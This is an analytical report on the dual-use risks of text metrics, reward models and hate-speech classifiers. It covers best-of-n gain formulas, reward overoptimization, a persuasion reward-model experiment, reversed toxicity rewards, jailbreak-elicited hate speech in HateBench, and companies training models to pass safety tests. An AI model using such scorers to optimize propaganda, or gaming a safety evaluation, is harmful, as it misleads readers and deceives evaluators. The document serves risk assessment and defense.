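Older metrics could miss a complete reversal of meaning. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* gives an example in which a version of BLEURT scored a sentence 0.67 even though it contradicted the reference. The paper also measures how far a metric's score falls when someone negates a good translation. The drop was 0.15 for that version of BLEURT and 0.93 for the paper's new metric. A developer who relies on the new metric has a much stronger reason to fix a generator that drops the word "not".

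Models that evaluate text can also help to remove hateful or dangerous content. Lan and colleagues had models correct responses in five kinds of task. The models scored highest on average at making harmful responses harmless, with 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.3 for correcting translations. Most people who use text generators want accurate, civil text, so the benefit could easily exceed what a few propagandists gain.

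Arguing that the benefits outweigh the risk means accepting that there is some risk, so this argument doesn't support the claim that evaluation is free of risk. It also needs evidence about who gains more from such tools, and a metric's accuracy score doesn't measure that.

Metrics that rely on a reference also have the problem that they measure agreement with the reference, not truth. Given "police killed the gunman" as the reference, the negation-aware metric should give a lower score to "police did not kill the gunman", even if the shooting never happened and the second sentence is true. A propagandist could use the same metric to check that fifty rewrites of a false story all preserve the false claim. A reader who sees only an altered post cannot use the metric, because they have no original to compare the post with.

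### Any tool can be misused

A more general defense is that people can misuse anything. A spelling checker corrects hateful leaflets as well as job applications, and nobody expects its makers to publish a warning. On this view, evaluation metrics no more need a warning than dictionaries or keyboards do.

This is a fair answer to someone who thinks the mere possibility of misuse is a reason to withhold a metric, but it doesn't show that all tools are equally open to misuse. Tools differ in how much they add to what a malicious person can already do, how much of their use is harmless, and whether anyone else can intervene. ROUGE adds almost nothing to a propagandist's abilities, while a reward model that predicts which insults hurt most could add a good deal and has few good uses.

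Such differences can arise within a single paper. The researchers who developed the negation-aware metric worried only about the accompanying negation tool. The tool analyzes a sentence's grammar to find a negation attached to a verb, then removes it or, if there is none, inserts one. It turns "I have never been to Paris" into "I have been to Paris", and "I enjoyed it so much" into "I did not enjoy it so much". The researchers warn that readers might overlook such a small change in a news article or a social media post. They still released the tool, along with the metric and the dataset, because they judged that its value to other researchers outweighed the possible misuse.

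The researchers could have kept the tool private without weakening the metric much. When they retrained the metric without the examples that the tool had helped to create, its sensitivity to negation fell from 0.93 to 0.82, still far above BLEURT's 0.15. But keeping the tool private would have done very little to prevent misuse. Anyone can insert "not" by hand, and a programmer could write similar rules. The tool mainly saves time for someone who wants to alter thousands of posts, and current language models can do that too. The decision to release it therefore looks right, and the researchers reached it by assessing the tool separately from the metric.

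Lan and colleagues took the examples for their task on harmful responses from an existing public dataset, and they acknowledge that these contain hate speech. They published them "despite the risks involved", noting that safety researchers already use the material widely. Since the data was already public, publishing it again probably added almost no risk. But on the checklist they said they had described safeguards for release, and the passage they cite covers privacy and annotators' pay without mentioning any limit on who can download the data.

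### The NeurIPS rule on direct paths to harm

Under the NeurIPS checklist, authors should point out any "direct path" from their work to a harmful application. For example, researchers who improve the quality of generative models can reasonably mention that people could use the improvement to make deepfakes for disinformation, but those who develop a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks needn't mention that it could help someone train a deepfake model faster.

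The number of steps to harm only partly explains the difference between the two examples, because a person who wants deepfakes could use the optimization algorithm to train a model without any other developer. How closely the research relates to the harmful product explains it better. The algorithm works equally well for weather forecasts and medical scans, whereas a better image generator makes the kind of thing the deceiver wants.

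A text metric falls between the optimization algorithm and a text generator. It is more specific than the algorithm, since its only purpose is to judge text, but it doesn't produce any. One sensible way to apply the rule is to look at what a paper demonstrates. If the researchers show that using their metric improves generated text, they have improved a generator and should mention misuse, as Kim and colleagues did for their actor-critic system. If they show only that its scores agree with human ratings, the work is closer to the optimization algorithm, and the rule can fairly be read as letting them leave misuse out.

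| Paper | What it evaluates | Answer on societal impact | Connection to better output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lu and colleagues | Generated images | No, because direct harm is unlikely | Suggest that results can guide training |
| Lan and colleagues | Models' critiques of text and code | Not applicable | Show that better critiques lead to better corrections |
| Lai and colleagues | Generated text | Yes, with benefits and risks | Expect better text and suggest use as a reward |

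By this standard, Lan and colleagues should have discussed misuse. Lu and colleagues had a reasonable case for leaving it out, but it was weaker than their answer implies, because they tested generators of human faces and identified which features the generators got wrong, and the checklist gives "generating fake profiles" as an example of harm. Lai and colleagues are the hardest to judge. They don't train a generator with their metric, but they claim better text as a benefit, and it would have been consistent to add that some people would misuse that text.

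An earlier version of the rule was stricter. NeurIPS (2022) told authors to mention a direct path "even if it's not specific to your work" and warned that foundational research can still affect society. It also suggested that a theoretical paper on fairness might caution readers against relying too heavily on mathematical metrics. None of these three passages appears in the version that Lan and colleagues reproduced in 2024. The earlier wording makes it harder to argue that a text metric is exempt, because a researcher who sees the path from better scores to better propaganda should mention it even if many other metrics share it.

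The answer makes little practical difference. In its 2022 guidelines, NeurIPS told authors that answering "no" or "not applicable" was generally not a reason to reject a paper. Many papers on text metrics also go through ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review system for language-processing conferences. It asks authors to discuss "any potential positive or negative societal impacts". This request isn't limited to direct impacts, so it seems to cover a metric's indirect effects.

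### A similar test in US biology policy

US policy on dangerous biology once relied on a similar idea. The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), gives the 2012 federal definition of dual use research of concern. The definition covers life-science research that could reasonably be expected to provide knowledge, products or technologies that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat".

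The definition has no exception for methods that only measure things. A laboratory test that shows which variant of a virus spreads best doesn't create a virus, but it would be very useful to someone trying to make a more dangerous one. This is a good reason not to rest the case for metrics on the fact that they don't generate text. A text metric would still fall outside a definition like this one. A propagandist could misapply it directly, by using it to pick the most fluent of fifty false stories, but that would hardly be a threat on the scale of an epidemic.

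The 2012 test is no longer current. The government adopted a new policy in 2024, and the White House approved a replacement for it on July 20, 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) summarizes the definition as research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" certain listed outcomes and could seriously harm society. The summary doesn't mention direct misapplication. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the potential consequences of research.

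Neither policy applies to language research. But if conferences took the same approach to text metrics, they would give less weight to how many people's choices separate a metric from a false story, and more to how much damage a slightly better false story can do.

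## How much a better scorer improves the text

The size of the risk depends on how much a better scorer improves the text. Most of the evidence on the slow route, in which metrics help a whole field build better generators, is about what researchers do with new metrics. For the fast route, in which one person uses a scorer to choose among drafts, a short formula estimates the improvement, and one large experiment measured the effect on people's opinions.

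### Whether developers adopt better metrics

A better metric can improve a generator only if people use it. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, reviewed twenty years of criticism of evaluation methods and found that improved methods are "rarely widely adopted". They checked 66 papers from three 2021 conferences and found that the average paper followed 27 percent of their recommended practices. Only 30 percent of the papers gave a reason for their choice of metric. Half made claims in the abstract about the overall quality of their output when they had evaluated something else.

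Gehrmann and colleagues blame incentives, since researchers gain more from publishing a new generator than from evaluating one carefully. They also describe a circular problem. People who develop metrics need recent machine-written texts with human ratings, but almost none of the 66 papers released either.

Later surveys mostly agree. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) counted 283 metric names across 634 uses in conference papers, a little over two uses per name. BLEU and ROUGE were still the most common, so a typical new metric reaches very few developers.

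Some newer evaluation methods have spread. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. BLEU appeared in 81.5 percent of the translation papers, but COMET has been the second most common translation metric since 2022. Papers using LLM judges rose from under 1 percent of the total before 2023 to 46 percent in 2025.

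The rise of LLM judges does not clearly support the slow route, in which better evaluation leads to better generators. An LLM judge is itself a text generator, which a company usually built for other purposes, so in this case the improvement in generators came first and led to better evaluation. Both effects could be real, and each would then speed up the other. Some researchers also adopted these judges without having found them more accurate, since only 37 percent of the papers that used one compared it with human ratings.

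These surveys count what researchers report in papers. They could understate the influence of a good metric, because a company may tune a commercial generator with metrics it never mentions. Still, the average new metric's gradual influence on generators probably ends soon after publication.

### Metrics as training signals

Developers can also use a metric as the reward when training a generator. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, report that developers also select training data with metrics that need no reference. They describe the reward models behind modern chatbots as "basically the same" as reference-free metrics that learn from human judgments, and conclude that improving such metrics now matters for training generators as well as for evaluating them.

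The errors that the metric misses also matter for training. Ito and colleagues cite a test that used COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference, to filter training data. It was good at detecting wrong word order but poor at detecting numbers that differed from those in the source. A team that relied on it could train a generator that writes well-ordered sentences containing wrong figures.

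Under the heading "Better metrics will lead to better models", Gehrmann and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether training on a better metric produces better text. Choshen and colleagues (2020) found that when reinforcement learning improved translation systems, the improvement was a side effect of how training changed the model's probabilities and was unrelated to what the reward measured. It appeared even when the reward measured similarity of meaning instead of BLEU. But Shu and colleagues (2021) got significant improvements by training translation systems on BLEURT. Their result is some of the best support for the claim that better metrics lead to better generators, although it comes from translation, where yearly competitions supply unusually many human ratings.

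A metric that wins a competition may be the wrong one to train a generator on, because the spread of its scores matters as well as their agreement with human raters. In reinforcement learning, a generator learns from the differences between the scores of its own outputs. If a reward model ranks two drafts correctly but scores them 0.71 and 0.70, the generator learns slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports experiments in which more accurate reward models sometimes gave worse results within a fixed training budget, because their scores varied too little. In some cases, even the true reward did worse than an imperfect substitute. The best reward model also differed from one generator to another.

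### The gain from choosing the best draft

Suppose someone on the fast route has n drafts. The drafts' true quality Q has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and score and quality are jointly normal with correlation r. Then a draft whose score lies z standard deviations above average has expected quality

E[Q | z] = μ + rσz.

The highest of n scores lies on average mₙ standard deviations above the mean, where mₙ is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables. The expected gain over a randomly chosen draft is therefore

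gain = r × σ × mₙ.

For 12 drafts, m₁₂ is about 1.63, so a scorer with r = 0.3 improves the text by 0.49 standard deviations, and one with r = 0.6 improves it by 0.98. A person using the weaker scorer would need more than 1,000 drafts to match the better one.

| Number of drafts | mₙ | Gain in standard deviations, r = 0.3 | Gain in standard deviations, r = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
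| 12 | 1.63 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.67 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

"Quality" here can mean whatever the user wants from the text. Suppose a propagandist's drafts of a false story convince 20 percent of readers on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Using the weaker scorer to choose from 12 drafts, the propagandist would get one that convinces about 22 percent of readers, compared with about 24 percent using the better scorer. If the drafts were more alike, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the figures would be 20.5 and 21 percent.

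The formula supports the worry in one respect, because the gain is proportional to r but grows very slowly with the number of drafts. A much better scorer therefore improves the text far more than extra computing time does.

But new metrics rarely double r. For jointly normal variables, Kendall's tau converts to r by the formula r = sin(πτ/2), so the small improvement in *DiffScore* on translations raises r from about 0.51 to 0.53. With 12 drafts, the newer metric would add 0.03 standard deviations to the quality of the chosen text. Someone with the older metric could make up the difference by generating 14 drafts instead of 12.

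The derivation assumes that the drafts are independent, that no scores tie, and that score and quality stay jointly normal even for the most extreme drafts. Real scorers violate all of this to some extent. Even so, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that a similar model works well. They liken optimizing text against a reward model to choosing among independent normal variables with noisy feedback, and they prove that the gain can be at most

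σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of text comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K is the maximum Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence allowed between the optimized generator and the original. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.57 for 12 drafts. With plenty of training data, the bound on the improvement is then 1.77σ. A perfect scorer would reach 1.63σ, so the bound is fairly tight.

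To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Curves of the predicted shape fitted the results closely, with R² between 97 and 99 percent. Extra data brings sharply diminishing returns because of the logarithm in the formula. If K isn't the constraint, raising pM from 1,000 to 1,000,000 increases the maximum gain by only about 38 percent.

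### Why published correlations can overstate the gain

The r in the formula is the correlation among drafts for the same prompt, but researchers often report the correlation across all prompts instead. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at 0.27 within prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and a judge that gives all of those answers low scores will have a higher overall correlation without being any better at choosing among them.

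Under the normal model, a perfect scorer (r = 1) gains σmₙ, and an imperfect one should achieve a fraction r of that, however many drafts there are. For GPT-5, the predicted fraction was 27 percent and the actual one was 21 percent. Ties probably explain some of the shortfall, since the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in two-thirds of the pairs.

Landesberg also tested five judges on a separate sample of 500 prompts:

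| Judge | Correlation across all prompts | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation predicts the share of the gain to within six percentage points for every judge, a good result for such a simple formula. Switching from the worst of these five judges to the best would yield almost four times as much gain from selection.

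Most of those responses came from different models or different instructions, whereas a propagandist would more likely take several drafts from one model. Landesberg tested selection among one model's drafts in a pilot with 24 prompts. The overall correlation was 0.70, but selection captured only 2.2 percent of the possible gain. That figure is unreliable with so few prompts, but it suggests that choosing among drafts from one model is harder.

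Published correlations also depend on which texts the researchers include. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though the model was no better at distinguishing good responses from slightly better ones. So a metric can show a much higher correlation and still be of little use to someone choosing among fifty competent versions of a false story.

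How the user questions a judge can matter as much as which judge they use. On a set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which response was better, instead of having it score each one separately, raised the share of the gain from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. But in a stricter test with four candidates, separate scoring did better once Landesberg accounted for the amount of text the judge had to process.

### When optimization goes too far

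Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that with enough optimization against an imperfect scorer, true quality starts to fall, although according to the best-of-n formula more drafts always help. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a generator against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

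Their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized generator and the original. The gold score R is

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β describes how quickly the scorer's errors reduce it. The researchers chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

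Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 (invented values). Choosing from 12 drafts gives d = 1.25 and a gold score of 0.94. The gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 drafts and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. If a better scorer halves β, the gold score rises by 17 percent with 12 drafts and by 50 percent with 1,400. A more robust scorer therefore helps most when people optimize hard against it. A propagandist with a dozen drafts is far from the peak under either scorer, so overoptimization would do little to stop them.

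If a score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing a higher score would always give higher expected quality, so such noise alone can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep favoring length after it stops helping. A scorer for false stories might similarly keep rewarding alarming details after readers stopped believing the story.

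Two of their other results show limits to what a scorer can do. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. And a generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from the same reward model than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. However, the final judge in these experiments was a model, so they don't show how readers would have rated the texts.

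Later work found the same pattern without a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods when GPT-4's preferences were the measure of quality, and correcting for length did not solve the overoptimization problem. These methods also weaken the case against publishing metrics, because someone with the right preference data can train a generator without a metric.

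### A scorer built for persuasion

The best evidence about the fast route comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and researchers from the University of Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group who had no such conversation.

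The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In the first, they fine-tuned a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change. At every turn, the chatbot produced 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment), and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive.

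The reward model made open models, which anyone can download, 2.32 percentage points more persuasive. Fine-tuning on examples added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The reward model raised a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points of persuasion to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far larger and more expensive to run.

The reward model also lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning on examples raised it by 4.89 points. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The reward model favored replies with more factual claims, true or false, and across the experiments, conversations with more such claims tended to be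 more persuasive.

A simple instruction increased persuasiveness about as much as the reward model did. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive, on average, than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. This figure and the one for the reward model come from different sets of models, so the comparison is rough. Still, a propagandist can write that instruction in a minute, while training the reward model took more than 56,000 conversations with people who reported their opinions before and after.

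### Why the strongest models gained less

The reward model added much less to models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively. The effect was −0.08 points in the second experiment and 0.80 in the third, with a weighted average of 0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so the reward model has "less variable samples" to choose from.

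In the best-of-n formula, that means a smaller σ. Going from 12 candidates to 20 raises mₙ from 1.63 to 1.87, so the third experiment should have produced a slightly larger gain than the second if nothing else had changed. Dividing each gain by mₙ gives an rσ of about 1.4 points for the open models and 0.4 for the commercial models in the third experiment. If the reward model was equally accurate for both groups, the commercial models' replies varied only about 30 percent as much in persuasiveness as the open models' replies. This is a rough estimate, since the reward model chose a reply at every turn but the formula describes a single choice.

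A lower r could also explain the difference, but the reward model was trained on conversations with GPT-4o, so there is no obvious reason for it to be worse at judging GPT-4o and similar models. The number of factual claims also suggests that σ was smaller for the commercial models. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation for the open models but only 0.32 for the commercial models in the third experiment, as one would expect if the commercial models' candidates resembled each other more.

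The researchers' design also reduced σ, because they fixed the persuasion strategy for each conversation and all 12 or 20 candidates followed it. A propagandist could use the scorer to choose among a story, a list of statistics and a moral appeal, so the candidates would vary more. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore consider their result a likely lower bound on what a reward model can do.

However, the researchers gave the open models in the experiment only basic chat training, while many downloadable models now come with extensive training from their developers. If that training makes replies more alike, a propagandist who uses such a model should expect the scorer to add closer to 0.6 points than 2.3, though the model would probably be more persuasive to begin with.

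Hackenburg and colleagues released all their code and replication materials, which would help anyone repeat the method. The trained reward model is harder to obtain because they built it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers use a tuned model but not download it. A propagandist would need to train a replacement and would probably use an open model, since OpenAI can cut off an account.

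### What the experiment implies for ordinary metrics

The experiment shows that a scorer can make a text generator more persuasive, at least in a paid survey. It is weak evidence about metrics such as BLEURT or COMET, because the researchers built their reward model to predict changes of opinion. A general metric predicts how raters judge quality, and good writing is only one thing that might change a reader's mind.

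Suppose a metric correlates with quality at 0.5, quality correlates with persuasiveness at 0.3, and the metric has no other connection to persuasiveness. The metric's correlation with persuasiveness is then 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and a propagandist who uses it to choose the best of 12 drafts gains 0.24 standard deviations of persuasiveness. If researchers raise the metric's correlation with quality to 0.6, the gain becomes 0.29. That improvement would be large enough to publish, but it adds only 0.05 standard deviations of persuasiveness. A metric that penalizes unsupported claims might choose less persuasive drafts.

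Hackenburg and colleagues also compared their reward model with using no scorer, not with an ordinary LLM judge instructed to pick the most convincing reply. If such a judge came close to the reward model, nobody would need 56,000 conversations to build a persuasion scorer, and each improvement in general-purpose judges would help propagandists a little. If it did much worse, the danger would come mainly from data on what changes people's minds, which ordinary metric research doesn't collect.

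## Tools that score harmful text: what attackers and defenders gain

Toxicity classifiers are built to detect harmful text, and researchers check them on test sets of hateful text. A propagandist and a newspaper both want the highest score on an ordinary quality metric, but a chatbot company wants low toxicity scores, while someone who spreads hatred may want high ones.

A company can use a toxicity classifier to keep the least toxic of several replies (best-of-n selection), and someone else can use the same classifier to keep the most toxic of them.

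### Reversing a scorer

Training also works in both directions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI give a formula for the ideal result of training a generator on a score r while keeping it close to the language model it started from. The probability that the trained generator writes a text y is proportional to

ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where ρ(y) is the original model's probability of writing y, and β sets how strongly training holds the generator to its old behavior. Changing the sign of r turns a penalty into a reward and leaves everything else in the formula alone.

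Suppose, with invented values, that 1 percent of a model's replies are hateful, the classifier scores hateful replies 0.9 and civil ones 0.1, and β is 0.2. Training the model to avoid high scores divides the odds of a hateful reply by e⁴, or about 55, so one reply in 5,400 is hateful. Training it to seek high scores instead multiplies the odds by the same factor, and 36 percent of replies are hateful.

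OpenAI once accidentally trained a model to write the text its human raters would like least. In one experiment, raters picked the most "positive and happy" of four ways to continue a story. A reward model learned from their choices, and training pushed the generator toward high scores. While reworking the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the penalty for drifting away from ordinary language, so the model kept writing fluent English as training pushed it toward low-rated text. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, a result the researchers called "maximally bad output". They were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

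Nobody on the team had tried to build a scorer for obscenity. It was enough that the raters' instructions marked it down.

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported that their drug discovery software, which normally steered away from toxic molecules, proposed large numbers of dangerous compounds when they had it favor toxicity instead. The scorer probably matters more for molecules than for hate speech, because few people can tell by looking at a molecule whether it is deadly, while anyone who wants to insult a group can already recognize an insult.

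### What a reversed classifier rewards

A high toxicity score is only a rough guide to what an attacker wants. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at which words most affected the scores of three hate speech detectors (toxicity classifiers specialized for attacks on groups). "Inferior" and "weak" ranked high, but the most influential word for all three was "gay", which is not an insult in itself. A generator that maximized such a score might learn to mention particular groups as often as possible without writing anything that would turn a reader against them.

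Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, ran into a similar problem while developing a defense against people who retrain language models for harmful purposes. To test the defense, they had to do such training themselves. They write that, in extreme cases, a model may learn to give answers that the reward model rates as very harmful but that people judge harmless. This overoptimization protects the public in this case, and Feng and colleagues call fixing it a "double-edged sword". A scorer that is harder to exploit helps defenders measure a model's harmfulness more accurately, but it also makes harmful training more likely to succeed.

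This worry is more direct than the usual one about metrics, and it comes from people who work on defense. The risk is also hard to avoid through design, because the scoring errors that spoil an attacker's training also mislead defenders. Correcting them helps both sides unless the improved scorer stays private.

A ready-made classifier may be a poor substitute for human ratings collected for a particular purpose. Ziegler and colleagues trained one generator with an existing classifier of positive and negative reviews, and another with human choices between story continuations. Raters preferred the second generator's output in 77 percent of cases. By analogy, a general toxicity classifier would probably be little help in predicting which insults would hurt a particular group most or win over a particular audience.

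### Cheating on tests and training on them

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* warns of another kind of misuse, in which people use its tests to cheat in evaluations. It also shows how to catch some of this cheating. A learned metric called UniEval gave a meaningless text 0.905, higher than the 0.864 average for summaries written by people. ROUGE-L gave the same text only 0.126, against 0.286 for the human summaries, so a developer who checks both metrics would notice.

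Cheating on a safety test could do more damage than cheating on a summarization leaderboard, which mostly wastes other researchers' time. A company could release a model that readily produces hate speech and advertise its good safety score.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, discuss tests for abilities that could contribute to disasters, such as designing weapons, attacking computer networks or manipulating people. They call the datasets for such tests dual use, because other people could train models on them. They also compare training a model to pass a test to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars passed emissions tests that they would have failed on the road. Keeping a test set private prevents outsiders from using it to teach a model the dangerous ability, and prevents a company from using it to teach a model to pass.

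They also advise caution with three other products of such testing: results, which can reveal that something is possible; techniques for drawing out a hidden ability, which may work on similar models; and models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous, which could do harm themselves. They worry most about these models when making them dangerous took original research, which they compare to gain-of-function work on viruses.

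The argument about datasets is weaker for hate speech, because the web already holds far more hateful text than any test set, whereas a set of correct answers about weapons could contain knowledge that few people have. Someone trained a language model called GPT-4chan on posts from a message board notorious for racism, and didn't need a toxicity classifier to do it. Bots running the model published 15,000 posts in one day, about 10 percent of the board's total, according to Shen and colleagues.

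### How defenders use classifiers

Defenders use toxicity classifiers at several stages. Before training, a developer can remove hateful pages from the data, as Google has done with Perspective, its classifier for abusive comments. During training, the developer can reward low toxicity scores, a practice known as detoxification. Before release, auditors can count how often the model produces hateful text, and OpenAI used its own moderation model to check GPT-4 this way. Social media companies also run classifiers on users' posts.

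All of this depends on the classifiers' accuracy, and most of them were trained on text that people wrote. HateBench tests whether they also work on text from language models. Shen and colleagues gave six models six prompts, three negative and three positive or neutral, about each of 34 identity groups, such as religions, nationalities and sexual orientations. They ran each prompt three times on its own and three times inside each of two jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards. People labeled all 11,016 resulting texts as hateful (3,641), not hateful (4,197) or refusals (3,178). Only 340 of the hateful texts came from prompts without a jailbreak.

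The researchers set the refusals aside and ran eight detectors on the remaining 7,838 texts. They scored each detector with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful texts that the detector flags) and is 1 for a perfect detector. TweetHate, which anyone can download, scored highest at 0.864, followed by OpenAI's moderation model at 0.852. Most detectors did worse on posts written by people (Perspective's score fell from 0.821 to 0.679), so attackers don't seem to escape detection just by having a language model do the writing.

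### Do better generators evade detection?

Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to work less well on text from newer language models. Their main example is Perspective, whose F1 was 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 but only 0.621 on text from GPT-4. If better generators produced hate speech that detectors miss, that would seriously strengthen the worry about metrics.

Perspective scored lower on GPT-4's texts because it raised more false alarms. Under the jailbreaks, GPT-4 swore a lot even when it was being friendly, and 53 percent of its harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17 percent for GPT-3.5. Perspective correctly passed 81.5 percent of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3 percent of GPT-4's. These figures imply that it caught about 98 percent of GPT-4's hateful texts, against about 94 percent of GPT-3.5's. TweetHate's accuracy barely fell, from 0.840 on GPT-3.5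 to 0.824 on GPT-4.

False alarms are still a problem, especially when hateful text is rare. TweetHate's precision and recall imply that it caught 81 percent of the hateful texts in HateBench and wrongly flagged about 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. At those rates, in a million posts of which 1 percent were hateful, it would catch about 8,100 of the 10,000 hateful posts and wrongly flag about 84,000 others. A developer filtering training data can probably accept losing 8 percent of it, but a social media company can't delete ten innocent posts for every hateful one. The company needs people to review flagged posts, or a stricter threshold that misses more hateful ones. A more accurate classifier would therefore help defenders a great deal.

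### The detectors a year later

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They reran the detectors on the original texts, then generated 16,524 new texts with the six original models and three newer ones.

The two papers seem to calculate F1 differently. Shen and colleagues averaged it over hateful and harmless texts, while Becker and colleagues' numbers generally match F1 for hateful texts alone. The 2025 column below shows the older results, recalculated from the published precision and recall so that the two columns are comparable.

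| Detector | F1 on hateful texts, 2025 | F1 on hateful texts, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI text-moderation | 0.849 | 0.838 |
| TweetHate | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| LFTW | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Perspective | 0.818 | 0.819 |
| HSBERT | 0.795 | 0.793 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.785 | 0.802 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.722 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.724 | 0.811 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | not tested | 0.838 |

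Most detectors' performance barely changed. The large gain for one version of Detoxify may reflect an update, as Becker and colleagues suggest, but they also chose each detector's threshold to maximize F1 on the same texts, which inflates the 2026 results. OpenAI's newer detector, omni-moderation, did no better than the one it replaced.

The choice of threshold can make a detector flag more harmless texts than hateful ones. In one of Becker and colleagues' tests, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. One harmless text that the detectors flagged began "Gay people are awesome". A platform with those settings would mostly silence people who speak well of the group it wants to protect. Becker and colleagues attribute the problem, which did not appear in the original study, to their own thresholds.

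Becker and colleagues also write that detectors still do much worse on text from newer models such as GPT-5. But the GPT-5 model they tested produced no hateful text, so we can use its output only to measure how often detectors wrongly flag text as hateful.

### Whether newer models refuse more often

Each model received 1,836 prompts in each study that included it. The table lists together Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT, which anyone can download.

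| Model | Hateful texts, 2025 | Hateful texts, 2026 | Refusals, 2025 | Refusals, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 335 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 789 | 1,137 |
| Four older open models | 2,241 | 3,346 | 2,054 | 344 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 | not tested | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS | not tested | 0 | not tested | 1,520 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | not tested | 1,253 | not tested | 6 |

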